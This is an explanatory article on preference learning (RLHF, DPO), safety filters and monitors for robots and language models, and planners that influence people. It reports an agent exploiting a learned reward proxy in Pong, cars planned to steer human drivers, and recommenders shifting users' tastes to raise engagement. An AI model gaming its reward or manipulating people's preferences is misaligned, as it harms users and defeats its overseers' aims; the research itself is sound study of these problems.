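A robot learning how fast to reach for a plate, anywhere between 0 and 10 metres per second, might ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1. The question splits the possible speeds evenly, but nobody can tell the two apart. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved that volume removal gives its highest possible score to two identical options, because the person is equally likely to pick either. The method had worked in practice only because the search usually got stuck on some other question before it found this useless one.

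The group, which included Sadigh, replaced volume with information gain, a criterion Mindermann's group had already used. Information gain gives a question a lower score if the person would be unsure of the answer. Suppose that, for each question below, the robot thinks the person is equally likely to prefer either option. The questions differ only in how often a person picks the option they prefer.

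| Options | Person picks the preferred one | Volume score | Information gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 50% | 0.5 | 0 bits |
| Slightly different | 60% | 0.5 | 0.03 bits |
| Clearly different | 95% | 0.5 | 0.71 bits |

Volume removal gives all three questions the same score, while information gain gives the highest score to the one the person can answer, and takes no more computation. Bıyık and colleagues also let the robot subtract a penalty from each question's score to account for things like the person's time, and proved that it should stop asking once no question's information gain outweighs its penalty.

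With simulated users, choosing questions by information gain led to faster learning in all four test environments and fewer wrong answers, especially early on. Fifteen people then tried the method in simulations of driving and of a robot that throws objects into baskets, and twelve tried it with a real Fetch robot. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which was which. They found the information-gain questions easier in every setting. In the two simulations, they also compared the final results and preferred the behaviour produced by information gain. The method still depends on an accurate model of which questions people find hard.

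Participants also have to wait while the robot works out each new question. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, had the robot choose several questions at a time. In *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024), ten people answered 150 questions, in batches of ten, for each of two simulations, one of driving and one of a throwing robot. About 70 questions were enough to produce safe, sensible driving. Participants again had similar preferences for driving, but their preferences for the throwing robot differed, so the method could pick up individual preferences where they existed.

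### Human feedback at OpenAI and DeepMind

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used comparisons to train neural networks. The researchers, from OpenAI and DeepMind, wanted to train agents on tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but can't demonstrate it or write a reward function for it. Modern reinforcement learning takes hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far too much for a person to score. They therefore trained a second network to predict people's judgments, and the agent learned from its predictions. Three processes run at the same time:

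1. The agent acts and learns from the predicted reward.
2. The software picks pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and a person says which is better, that they are equally good, or that they can't compare them.
3. The reward network adjusts its predictions to fit all the answers so far.

The choice model is again Boltzmann-rational, applied to the total predicted reward of each clip. People make some mistakes however easy the question is, which the basic formula does not allow for, so Christiano's group added a 10 per cent chance that the person answers at random. Even an obviously worse clip therefore has at least a 5 per cent chance of being chosen.

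With 700 answers from people, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks, although they never saw the true reward. Results with 5,500 answers on seven Atari games were more mixed. In the driving game Enduro, agents trained on people's answers did better than agents trained on the game's own score with a comparable method, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking. In Q*bert, the agent never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

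The group also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task for which nobody had a reward function. This took 900 answers and less than an hour. People gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of what the agents did. The group estimated that, for a typical Atari run, 5,000 answers cost about $36 at the US minimum wage and the computing cost about $25.

When people made all their comparisons at the start of training, the agent later reached situations that the reward network had never learned about. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and kept up the same rally endlessly. This is another example of the proxy-reward problem, though here the proxy was learned rather than written.

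### Did RLHF come from HRI?

TAMER, which Brad Knox and Peter Stone published in 2009, is the oldest of the three methods usually mentioned in this connection. A person watches an agent and gives it feedback. The agent learns to predict that feedback and uses the prediction as its reward. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) explains that this reward can entirely replace the one from the environment. TAMER had a learned model of human judgment eight years before Christiano's paper, but it used direct feedback instead of comparisons. *Deep TAMER*, a version with deep neural networks, followed in September 2017.

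| | TAMER | Christiano and colleagues | Sadigh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 2009 | June 2017 | July 2017 |
| Person's task | Give feedback on behaviour | Compare two clips | Compare two drives |
| Learned reward | Prediction of the feedback | Neural network | Weights on five features |
| Choice of questions | None | Clips on which several networks disagree | Drives designed to remove most volume |

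The two 2017 papers came out a month apart, so the two groups probably did not build on each other's published work. Christiano's paper does not cite Sadigh's, and Sadigh's thesis cites neither Christiano's paper nor TAMER. But both groups cite much of the same earlier research on learning from preferences, by Riad Akrour, Aaron Wilson, Christian Daniel and others.

Christiano and colleagues describe their basic approach as Akrour's, with larger networks and harder tasks. Akrour's group had asked for comparisons of whole trajectories and assumed that the reward was linear in hand-coded features. Christiano's group put questions to people in a way that closely follows work by Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli, who had tested their method only with simulated answers. The choice model goes back to a 1952 statistical method for ranking by paired comparisons. Christiano and colleagues also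 mention TAMER as a precedent, though it used a less similar algorithm in much simpler settings.

The method does have links to HRI and robotics. Christiano's group writes that it could be seen as an assistance game in which the person can act only by stating preferences. This connects the method to the Berkeley theory, but the algorithm doesn't depend on that theory. Robotics contributed more concretely to how the algorithm selects questions, which resembles a method that Daniel's group presented at a robotics conference in 2014. Many of the test tasks also used simulated robots.

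HRI researchers mainly contributed methods for choosing questions carefully, which early RLHF hardly needed. Christiano's group selected clips by a rough measure of disagreement and found that on some tasks this did worse than choosing at random. The difference makes sense because a household robot has one owner with limited patience and must choose its questions carefully, whereas a company can pay contractors to answer thousands. RLHF is better described as sharing origins with active preference learning than as descending from it.

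### Ideas in both directions

The two lines of research soon met, with Bıyık and Sadigh citing Christiano's paper in October 2018. Robotics researchers were also finding hand-coded features too limited. Christiano's group had used a neural network for the whole reward, but *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (Katz, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) kept the hand-coded features for driving and added one that a neural network learned from the comparisons. The combined reward predicted people's choices better than the hand-coded features alone.

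Language models then offered a way to avoid asking people most of these questions. In *Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023), a person described the behaviour they wanted in words, or gave a few examples, once at the start. A language model such as GPT-3 then judged the agent's behaviour throughout training, and its judgments served as the reward. Agents trained this way matched users' aims better than agents whose reward came from supervised learning on labelled examples. Sadigh co-wrote the paper, but its three test tasks were games and negotiations rather than robot tasks.

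The language model's judgment is still a proxy, and it can rest on a wrong reading of the prompt or miss something the person forgot to mention. The idea has since returned to robotics. *RDA* (2026) and *ROOT* (2026), both on automated reward design, cite Kwon's paper alongside work in which models that process both images and text supply the reward.

### Training without a separate reward model

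The most influential contribution from a robot-learning group is probably *direct preference optimisation* (DPO). Its senior author, Chelsea Finn, runs such a group at Stanford. She had earlier worked at Berkeley with Sergey Levine and Pieter Abbeel on inverse reinforcement learning with neural networks. Christiano's group cited that work as part of the trend it was joining. Researchers from outside robotics also contributed to DPO. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) lists among Finn's co-authors Christopher Manning, a specialist in language processing, and Stefano Ermon, who works on machine learning more generally.

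RLHF normally trains a reward model on people's choices and then uses reinforcement learning to raise the predicted reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the original language model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) combines the two stages. It relies on a known result about the best possible model under that penalty:

P(reply under best model) ∝ P(reply under original model) × exp(reward / τ)

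Here τ is the strength of the penalty. The formula is the Boltzmann-rational model with an extra factor for the original model's habits, and 1/τ plays the part of β. Read backwards, it gives the reward that would make any trained model the best one. For a given prompt, that reward is

reward = τ × log(P(reply under trained model) / P(reply under original model)) + a constant

The constant is hard to compute, but it is the same for every reply to the prompt, so it cancels out when a person compares two replies. Training can then adjust the language model directly until its implied rewards fit people's choices. This is inverse reinforcement learning with the language model as the observed agent, which is why the paper's subtitle is "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model".

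Suppose τ = 1, and the original model gives reply A a probability of 0.2 and reply B a probability of 0.4, but a person prefers A. Training starts from a copy of the original model, so the two implied rewards are equal at first and the predicted chance that the person chooses A is 50 per cent. If training moves both probabilities to 0.3, it multiplies A's probability by 1.5 and B's by 0.75. The predicted chance of choosing A is then 1.5 / (1.5 + 0.75), or 67 per cent.

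In the paper's tests, DPO did as well as or better than existing forms of RLHF, including those based on PPO, with almost no tuning. The paper left open how well DPO would work on unfamiliar inputs compared with a separate reward model, and whether it would also suffer from over-optimisation. These questions matter because basic DPO learns from a fixed set of comparisons, and training on fixed comparisons had led Christiano's agent into endless rallies in Pong.

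*Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) brought a similar idea back to tasks with many steps. DPO treats a whole reply as one action, but a robot acts many times in a row. The method uses an action's *advantage*, which is how much better the action is than what the agent would do on average. For the kind of ideal agent the paper assumes, the advantage is proportional to the logarithm of the probability that the agent takes the action. A clip's score is the sum of these logarithms, and training adjusts the agent so that the clips people preferred score higher. The agent can thus learn multi-step behaviour from comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

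Researchers from several of these lines of work wrote the paper. Joey Hejna led the project, and the advisers were Sadigh, Finn, Scott Niekum and Knox, who had created TAMER with Stone. Rafael Rafailov, first author on the DPO paper, suggested the link between advantages and probabilities. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, provided part of the funding. By 2023 it would have been hard to sort these ideas into robotics and alignment.

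### Preference training in 2025 and 2026

Developers now have two established ways to train on comparisons. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, teaches RLHF with a separate reward model and presents DPO as a simpler alternative that avoids the risk of a badly trained reward model undermining later training. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) adds that DPO is more stable to train. Researchers have also extended DPO to allow ties, much as Bıyık's group added an "About Equal" option to robots' questions in 2019.

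Comparisons are no longer the only source of reward. In programming, for example, automated tests can score a model's work. When the reward comes from people's choices, RLHF and DPO both rely on the Boltzmann-rational model of human choice, so any systematic bias in how people compare answers can end up in the trained model, with or without a separate reward model.

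## Safety filters at Princeton and Carnegie Mellon

The methods described so far all try to work out what people want. Control engineers often start from what must never happen, such as a collision, and keep the machine away from it. They use a *safety filter*, a monitor that overrides a controller when its next action would make a failure unavoidable. The controller can be a person, a program or a neural network, and the filter needs no information about the controller's goal. Andrea Bajcsy and Jaime Fernández Fisac took this kind of safety analysis from Berkeley to their own labs. Fernández Fisac, who sometimes publishes as Fisac, also works on assistance games.

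### When failure becomes unavoidable

The *failure set* contains every state that counts as a failure, such as a car touching an obstacle. A state outside this set can still be unsafe, because a fast car may already be too close to a wall to avoid hitting it. The *safe set* contains only the states from which some way of acting avoids failure forever. *Reachability analysis* is the mathematics of finding the safe set.

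It begins with a margin function, ℓ(x), which is negative when state x is a failure and otherwise measures how far away failure is. The value of a state is then:

V(x) = max over controllers of (min over disturbances of (min over time of ℓ))

The innermost term is the closest the system ever comes to failure. The *disturbance* stands for whatever the designers cannot predict, such as wind or a slippery road, within limits that they set. The analysis assumes the *worst-case disturbance*, which always does the most harm those limits allow, and the controller does the best it can against it. If V(x) is zero or more, x is in the safe set. Software can calculate V by working backwards:

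V(x) = min(ℓ(x), max over actions of (min over disturbances of V(next state)))

Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards, so a quick journey can make up for a small collision. Here only the worst moment counts.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle and can brake at 5 m/s². It needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 m to stop. If ℓ is the gap to the obstacle, the value at this speed is ℓ − 40 m.

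| Gap | Value | If the car brakes now |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 20 | It stops 20 m short |
| 40 m | 0 | It stops at the obstacle |
| 30 m | −10 | It hits the obstacle at 10 m/s |

The filter lets the driving program control the car while the value is above a small margin, and brakes otherwise. If the software checks ten times a second, a car at 20 m/s covers 2 m between checks, so the filter has to take over at a gap of about 42 m. At 10 m/s the car needs only 10 m to stop, so the filter would let it get much closer before braking.

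If the road might be wet and the designers allow for braking as weak as 4 m/s², the car needs 50 m to stop in the worst case. The filter then intervenes 10 m earlier, even on a dry road. Wider limits on the disturbance make the car safer but less useful, and if they are wide enough, no state is safe.

Braking hard at the last moment interferes with the driving program as little as possible, but it is abrupt. A *control barrier function* gives a smoother rule. According to the survey *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a filter that uses one makes the smallest change to a command that keeps the system in the safe region. The filter limits how fast the safety score may fall, and the limit tightens as the score nears zero. Suppose the score may fall by at most half its current value per second. A car travelling at 20 m/s then need not brake at a gap of 80 m, must brake at 2.5 m/s² at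 60 m, and must brake fully at 40 m.

### A quadrotor that learns to fly

The limits on the disturbance are hardest to set for a robot that is still learning to move. If they are too narrow, the robot can enter states it cannot escape, and if they are too wide, it has no room to learn. In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) had the robot revise the limits from its own measurements.

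Their model of the robot has a known part and an unknown disturbance that can vary by state. The robot compares its actual acceleration with the known part's prediction and treats the difference as a measurement of the disturbance. A Gaussian process, which estimates a function and its uncertainty from scattered measurements, then gives each state a range that should contain the disturbance with 95 per cent probability. The software recalculates V using the worst disturbance in each range.

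Recalculating took about two seconds, long enough for a quadrotor to crash. Between updates, the filter therefore also checks λ(x), the probability that the disturbance in the current state still lies within its range, given the latest measurements. The learned controller keeps running only if V(x) > 0 and λ(x) is above a threshold the designer chooses. Suppose the car's filter was designed for braking of at least 4 m/s² and then measured 3.5. The car would need 57 m to stop, so the filter should act at once instead of waiting for a gap of 50 m.

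Fisac and colleagues also proved that the model need not be right everywhere. The safe controller can keep the robot inside any contour of constant, nonnegative V, provided the ranges are correct along that contour. Checking a whole contour during flight was too slow, so the experiments checked only the current state, which is a weaker test.

In three experiments, quadrotors followed a changing target height in a room with a 2.8 m ceiling:

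- **Starting from nothing.** The first quadrotor began in mid-air with every setting of its learned controller at zero, so it fell. The filter ordered full thrust just above the floor. It kept intervening for about 40 seconds, which slowed the learning, because flight under the filter's control showed little about how the learned controller would fly. After a minute the quadrotor was roughly following the target, and it never crashed.
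- **Revising the model.** After 10 seconds of data, the second quadrotor calculated a safe set that was too large. As it flew lower, its measurements approached the edge of the predicted range, and the confidence check stopped it from descending. With 20 seconds of data it calculated a smaller set, and the check did not intervene again.
- **An unexpected wind.** In the third experiment, the researchers switched on a fan near the floor. With the confidence check, the quadrotor stayed out of the airflow. Without it, the quadrotor hit the ground repeatedly.

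The state in these experiments was two numbers, height and vertical speed. A grid with 100 values for each has 10,000 cells, but a similar grid for ten numbers would have 10^20, so the exact method is impractical for most robots.

This work came from control engineering. Claire Tomlin, one of Fernández Fisac's supervisors, co-wrote the paper, but Dragan did not. According to the Intent Lab's publication list, Dragan began co-writing papers with Tomlin, Fernández Fisac and Bajcsy in 2018 on predicting how people will move so that robots can avoid them. HRI therefore helped add human behavior to the analysis, but it did not supply the safety filter.

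### A conversation as a dynamical system

In *Human-AI Safety* (2024), Bajcsy and Fisac proposed extending the analysis to language models. RLHF and classifiers that block harmful text mostly evaluate one answer at a time, but whether an answer does harm can depend on what the person does several messages later. Bajcsy and Fisac distinguish people's values from their critical needs, such as avoiding injury or financial ruin. They treat values as part of the system's reward, which it should promote as well as it can, and critical needs as constraints, which it must always meet.

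In their example, a child who is home alone asks a chatbot how to make popcorn. The chatbot tells the child to put the kernels in a bowl, and then to put the bowl in the microwave. Each message looks harmless, but a metal bowl could start a fire. The analysis treats this exchange in the same way as the approach to an obstacle:

| | Car | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| State | Gap and speed | The model's internal representation of the conversation |
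| Action | Steering or braking | The model's next word or message |
| Disturbance | Slippery road | What the person does next |
| Rule for the next state | Physics | A network that updates the representation |
| Failure set | Collisions | Representations in which the model judges that the person may have come to harm |

With z for the internal representation, the value function becomes:

V(z) = max over the AI's strategies of (min over human behaviour of (min over time of ℓ(z)))

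The proposed filter has three parts. A fallback policy chooses messages only to avoid harm. A monitor checks whether the fallback would still avoid harm if the model sent its next message. If it would not, an intervention scheme replaces the message, for example with one that specifies a microwave-safe bowl.

According to a theorem Bajcsy and Fisac state for this design, the system never enters the failure set if the conversation starts in a state the monitor accepts and the person's behaviour stays within the predicted limits. This holds for any language model and any fallback, as long as the monitor accurately predicts whether the fallback will succeed. A poor fallback only makes the filter intervene more often. But the model's own judgments define the failure set, so the theorem does not cover harm the model fails to recognise. Bajcsy and Fisac also expect learned components to give only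 statistical assurances, which leave room for rare disasters.

### Predicting people and defining harm

Whether advice counts as safe then depends on which human responses the filter allows for. If it allows for anything a child could do, no advice is safe, because a child might microwave a metal bowl even after a warning. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest that designers could exclude reckless responses, such as knowingly doing something harmful. The warning then makes the conversation safe, but only if the child reads it and can tell which bowls are suitable.

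They propose using language models to generate plausible responses. This is easier than predicting what a particular person will do, because the filter requires only a set of possible responses, without their probabilities. However, the filter does not protect against a response that nobody included, just as an assistance game fails to account for an aim missing from its list.

Failure is also harder to define in conversation than on the road. Bajcsy and Fisac list four sources for a definition: rules that society sets and designers write into the system, common sense drawn from a language model, explicit statements such as a user's mention of an allergy, and needs that the system infers from a person's behaviour. Inferring needs brings back the problem that filters seemed to avoid, although the system has to infer only what would do serious harm. Bajcsy and Fisac describe their evidence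 that a language model can supply common sense as anecdotal. When they gave GPT-4 the popcorn conversation, it pointed out that the bowl might not be microwave-safe.

### Failures learned from images

Bajcsy's lab has made more progress on defining failure with robots. Spilling sweets from a bag is hard to define with a formula but easy to recognise in a photograph, so Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built a filter that learns from images. One network compresses camera images into a list of numbers called a latent state. A *world model* learns from recordings how each action changes the latent state, and a classifier learns from labelled images which latent states are failures. Reinforcement learning inside the world model then approximates V, so the robot does not have to cause more spills while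 the filter trains.

The researchers first tried this *latent safety filter* on a simulated car, for which they could calculate the exact answer. From 250 starting states where a perfect controller could stay safe, the filter kept the car safe in 240 using images, and a version that knew the car's true position kept it safe in 246. In another simulation, an arm had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. Over 50 runs, the filter cut failures from 36 to 20 per cent and raised successes from 64 to 80 per cent. In one failure, V turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, while the classifier detected a fall at step 28, when they were down.

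The training data for a real robot arm lifting an open bag of Skittles were 1,300 recordings, 150 of them demonstrations of spills. The filter reduced the number of runs with a spill by 63.6 per cent when it supervised a badly trained controller. It did not hinder a well-trained one, which spilled one Skittle in 15 runs.

A world model can be badly wrong about situations missing from its training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a simulation in which a car headed into a danger zone that the data had not covered, and the model predicted that the car would jump to somewhere safe. The paper's method, UNISafe, trains several networks to predict the next latent state and counts strong disagreement among them as a failure. The cautious robot in Lavaland avoided unfamiliar terrain for a similar reason.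 The table shows 1,000 simulated attempts to pull the middle block from a stack of three.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent safety filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7.2% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 37.7% |

UNISafe cut failures by a third compared with the plain latent filter, but it intervened about five times as often. On a real robot arm, it also reduced failures when the researchers replayed 50 sequences of moves that had toppled a Jenga tower. Seo and colleagues do not claim a formal guarantee for the whole filter. A failure rate of one in five would also be unacceptable in most safety-critical work.

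Later papers made the filters more flexible. *AnySafe* (2025) lets a user define the failure with an image while the robot is running. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) trains a single filter that takes constraints in ordinary language. Both are good answers to the complaint that designers must specify the failure in advance. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), also from Bajcsy's lab, replaces sudden overrides with small adjustments, but assumes that a failure is visible in the robot's observations.

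### Dangers the camera cannot see

That assumption often fails. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot arm hold a pan of wax on a hotplate. The filter was supposed to lift the pan before the wax passed 72°C. It did so in all 20 trials with an ordinary camera and an infrared one, but failed to lift the pan in 85 per cent of trials with the ordinary camera alone. The filter often intervened early enough, but its fallback left the pan on the hotplate because the world model had not learned that lifting it would help.

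Standard accuracy figures can hide this problem. A simple classifier using the ordinary camera labelled 87 per cent of moments correctly, but its accuracy was only 63 per cent when safe and unsafe moments counted equally.

The remedy was to train the world model to predict infrared images from ordinary ones. Without an infrared camera, the arm then lifted the pan in all 20 trials. It still could not estimate the temperature well, so it usually lifted the pan earlier than necessary.

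In a second task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. Because the bottle was opaque, camera images could show a spill but not whether one was coming. For more than half of the movements that caused a spill, the camera-only model had put the risk below 20 per cent. With a touch sensor on the gripper, the model made this mistake only once in 50 trials. Kim and colleagues then lowered the predicted-risk threshold at which the filter intervened, aiming to let through about 12 per cent of spills. Both versions let through 14 per cent. But when the bottle was empty, and pouring therefore harmless, the version with touch allowed 60 per cent of attempts and the camera-only version 18 per cent.

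A world model can also discard information that the camera captures, so adding sensors does not always help. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) compared filters that missed the same share of hazards. A filter whose latent state was trained only on safety labels refused about half as many safe actions as filters whose latent state was general-purpose or trained jointly for both purposes.

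Like the robot with one camera, a chatbot sees only part of the situation. It reads what a user types, but can't see the bowl in the user's hand or the effect of its words. The wax experiment suggests that learning to recognise danger is not enough if the training data leave out the information needed to choose a remedy.

### Filters on language models

Researchers have run safety filters on language models in simulation. In the fullest test, *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) from both labs turned a small language model, Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, into a filter called ReGuard. It reads a text description of the situation, estimates whether a proposed action leaves a way to avoid failure, and generates a replacement action if it doesn't. ReGuard learned from simulated outcomes, such as collisions, rather than from labeled text.

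In the driving test, a model read the positions of obstacles and chose to steer left, right or straight on. ReGuard reached the goal safely in 77.3 per cent of runs when it chose the actions itself. GPT-5, prompted to do the same job, succeeded in 39.5 per cent, and a filter given the car's exact position succeeded in 85.2 per cent. GPT-5 ran with minimal thinking and no training for the task, so its result is weak evidence of what current models could do. ReGuard also overestimated how often its own fallback could recover, recognising only 56 per cent of the actions from which it could not.

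The researchers also compared ReGuard with an ordinary guardrail, which they trained to predict whether the next action would cause a crash. When the guardrail detected danger, it stopped the simulation. This gave it the lowest failure rate but no more successes than an unfiltered model, and a real car cannot stop instantly. Adding a fallback policy hardly helped, because the guardrail reacted too late. A car moving at 20 m/s toward an obstacle 30 m away can no longer avoid a crash, but it still passes a test that checks only its next step. ReGuard had the highest success rate with all three language models it supervised, although the researchers had trained it with only the smallest.

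In a shopping test, the filter had to keep a basket under $50 by removing no more than five items. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven of eight starting baskets, while the small model ReGuard was built from succeeded with five.

Other groups filter the text itself. *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses a method related to control barrier functions to keep a small language model's output a set distance from text that a classifier would label toxic. Earlier filters of this kind let text come arbitrarily close to the classifier's boundary. The method does not control what a reader does next.

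Only one of ReGuard's tests included a person's response, which was simulated by another language model. The model played a driver who received advice in full sentences, and ReGuard's interventions raised the driver's success rate from 44.9 to 64.2 per cent. When the driver listened only to advice that sounded urgent, the rate rose from 26.4 to 41.6 per cent. The researchers gave ReGuard the correct manoeuvre in these runs, so they tested only how well it could persuade the driver.

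ReGuard's value function also doesn't assume a worst-case human, as the 2024 proposal did, so it lacks the theorem's protection against every allowed human response. Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a fixed definition of failure and a simulator that detects outcomes reliably. A driving simulator can detect a collision, but building one that detects whether a conversation has harmed someone is much harder.

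## From cars that influence drivers to chatbots that manipulate users

A safety filter is designed for the worst a person might do. In ordinary traffic, people are more predictable, and their actions depend partly on what the autonomous car does first. A car that treats other drivers as moving obstacles may wait a long time for a gap. If it edges into the next lane, the driver behind will probably slow down to let it in.

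In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (2016), Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, including Dragan, built a planner that finds such moves. Over the next eight years, Dragan co-wrote a series of papers in which the same mechanism gradually came to look dangerous.

### Planning through another driver

The planner solves one optimisation problem inside another:

driver's response to a plan = argmax over driver's actions of R_driver(plan, actions)

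car's plan = argmax over plans of R_car(plan, driver's response to that plan)

The car solves the inner problem to predict what the driver would do if it followed a given plan, and the outer one to pick the plan whose predicted result is best for the car. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, an article on the same research, describes this as a leader–follower game. Sadigh's group used inverse reinforcement learning to learn the driver's reward function from one person's driving in a simulator. They assumed that the driver can tell what the car is about to do, which is reasonable over a second or two. The car carries out only the first step of its plan, then replans.

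Suppose the car can stay in its lane or merge in front of a driver, who can keep going or brake.

| Car's plan | Driver's response | Worth to driver | Worth to car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | Keep going | 5 | 2 |
| Stay | Brake | 3 | 2 |
| Merge | Keep going | −10 | −20 |
| Merge | Brake | 3 | 6 |

A planner that predicts the driver will keep going whatever happens compares 2 for staying in its lane with −20 for merging, so it stays. The nested planner predicts that the driver will brake if the car merges, because the driver gets 3 for braking and −10 for keeping going. It therefore compares 2 for staying with 6 for merging, and merges.

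Real steering and braking vary continuously, so the software improves the plan by small adjustments. For each one it needs to know how much the driver's best response would shift. At the best response, the slope of the driver's reward is zero. Differentiating that condition gives, with c for the car's action and d for the driver's:

change in d per unit of c = −(∂²R_driver/∂d²)⁻¹ × ∂²R_driver/∂d∂c

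The planner produced manoeuvres that nobody had programmed. The car merged in front of a driver to slow them down, blocked two lanes to move a driver into the third, and backed up slightly at a junction to get another driver to go first.

Ten licensed drivers then tried the simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. The researchers compared a car that only tried to drive fast and avoid collisions with one that was also rewarded for affecting the person in a particular way. When the car planned for each effect, people drove more slowly (F(1,160) = 228.54), moved further to the intended side, and went first at the junction more often (p < 0.001 for every comparison). The drivers did not behave exactly as the model predicted, so even a rough model of one person was enough to influence others. However, the simulator was simple, and each test involved only one human driver.

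In the example, merging makes the driver lose 2 points, but the car's objective doesn't include that loss. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018), which Dragan co-wrote, adds a courtesy term to the objective. If the car loses 3 points for every point it makes the driver lose, merging is worth only 6 − 3 × 2 = 0, and the car stays in its lane. The paper also found that a courtesy term helps explain how people drive in recorded traffic.

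### Partners that had never met a person

The car's planner depended on a model of a human driver. Some of the best-known AI systems of the time, which played games like Go and StarCraft, had no such model because they learned largely by playing against other programs, often copies of themselves. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) asked in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* whether this method, called self-play, would also produce good teammates. Micah Carroll was then at Berkeley and later did a doctorate there under Dragan and Russell.

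The group expected self-play to fail in cooperation, where a person's mistakes can hurt the program instead of helping it. In one of their examples, a program playing against a person would earn 3 points if the person made the best move, but it earns 7 when the person makes a mistake. In another, a program playing with a person would earn 8 points if the person made the best move, but it earns only 1 because the person doesn't.

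They tested this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it for 20 points. There were five kitchens, some so cramped that the cooks kept bumping into each other. For each kitchen, the researchers recorded about 16 games between people. They used half of the recordings to train a program that imitated human play, and the other half to train a separate one for testing. They then trained an agent by reinforcement learning with the first program as its partner.

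Agents trained by self-play scored very well with copies of themselves but much worse with the test imitation. The human-aware agent, which had trained with a human model, did better with that imitation. Sixty people recruited online then played all five kitchens, each with one type of agent. In three kitchens, the human-aware agent scored higher than both the self-play agent and an agent trained with a changing population of other agents. In the other two, it scored about the same as the better of those alternatives. The type of agent had a significant effect on the score (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < 0.01), and the human-aware agent did significantly better than the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the population-trained agent (p < 0.01).

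The advantage was smaller with real people than in simulation, and Carroll's group suspected this was because people adapt. In a ring-shaped kitchen, self-play agents usually kept going round in one direction and colliding with their partner until the person gave way. In a cramped kitchen, people learned which route the agent always took and avoided it. The agents' inflexibility changed what people did, even though the agents had no model of people and no plan to influence them.

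Later results suggest that varied training can partly replace a human model. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained agents to handle several ways of sharing the work. In the ring-shaped kitchen, its method was the only one to beat the average score of people paired with an expert human, though the difference was barely significant (p = 0.045). *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varied both the surroundings and the partners, which were produced by self-play. In a study where 73 people played with six kinds of agent, agents trained this way coordinated better than those trained with earlier methods. Carroll and colleagues had suggested in 2019 that training across a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the lost performance.

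The Overcooked paper also drew directly on robotics. It said HRI researchers had already accepted that machines should not treat people as perfect planners, and cited the work on cars that influence drivers as an example.

### Recommendations that change what people want

A merging car can make another driver brake without changing where that driver wants to go. Carroll next studied machines that may change people's aims as well as their actions. Recommender systems choose the posts and videos in a social media feed, and companies increasingly train them by reinforcement learning to keep people engaged over a long period. If some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, a system can increase engagement by shifting people towards the easier ones.

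*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to predict, before a company releases a new recommender, how it would shift users' preferences. A neural network learns from records of what users saw and chose, then simulates how their preferences would develop under the new system. The researchers tested this on simulated users who chose according to the Boltzmann-rational model. Users with certain tastes more reliably chose the items they preferred, which meant a higher β and more engagement. Robotics research had treated β as fixed for each person, but here the recommender could raise it by changing the person's tastes.

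To decide which shifts were suspicious, the group scored each recommender's choices by users' preferences at the time, their original preferences, and the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations. The last set stands in for how people would change without the system. A penalised recommender learned to maximise all three scores together.

| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Original preferences | Preferences under random recommendations | Total |
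|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-term recommender achieved the most engagement, but judged by their original preferences, its users would have been better off with the short-sighted one. It had shifted their tastes into a small range, far from where they began. The penalty prevented the worst of this but reduced engagement by about 30 per cent. The penalised system's high total is partly built in, because the system was trained on exactly that total. The researchers had also designed the simulation so that manipulation would increase engagement. The study therefore shows that the incentive to manipulate can exist and that designers can measure it when they know users' real preferences. It does not show how often the incentive affects people on real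 platforms.

The warning also came from outside robotics. The paper cites several earlier studies, by researchers outside the Berkeley labs, that had described recommender systems' incentive to manipulate people.

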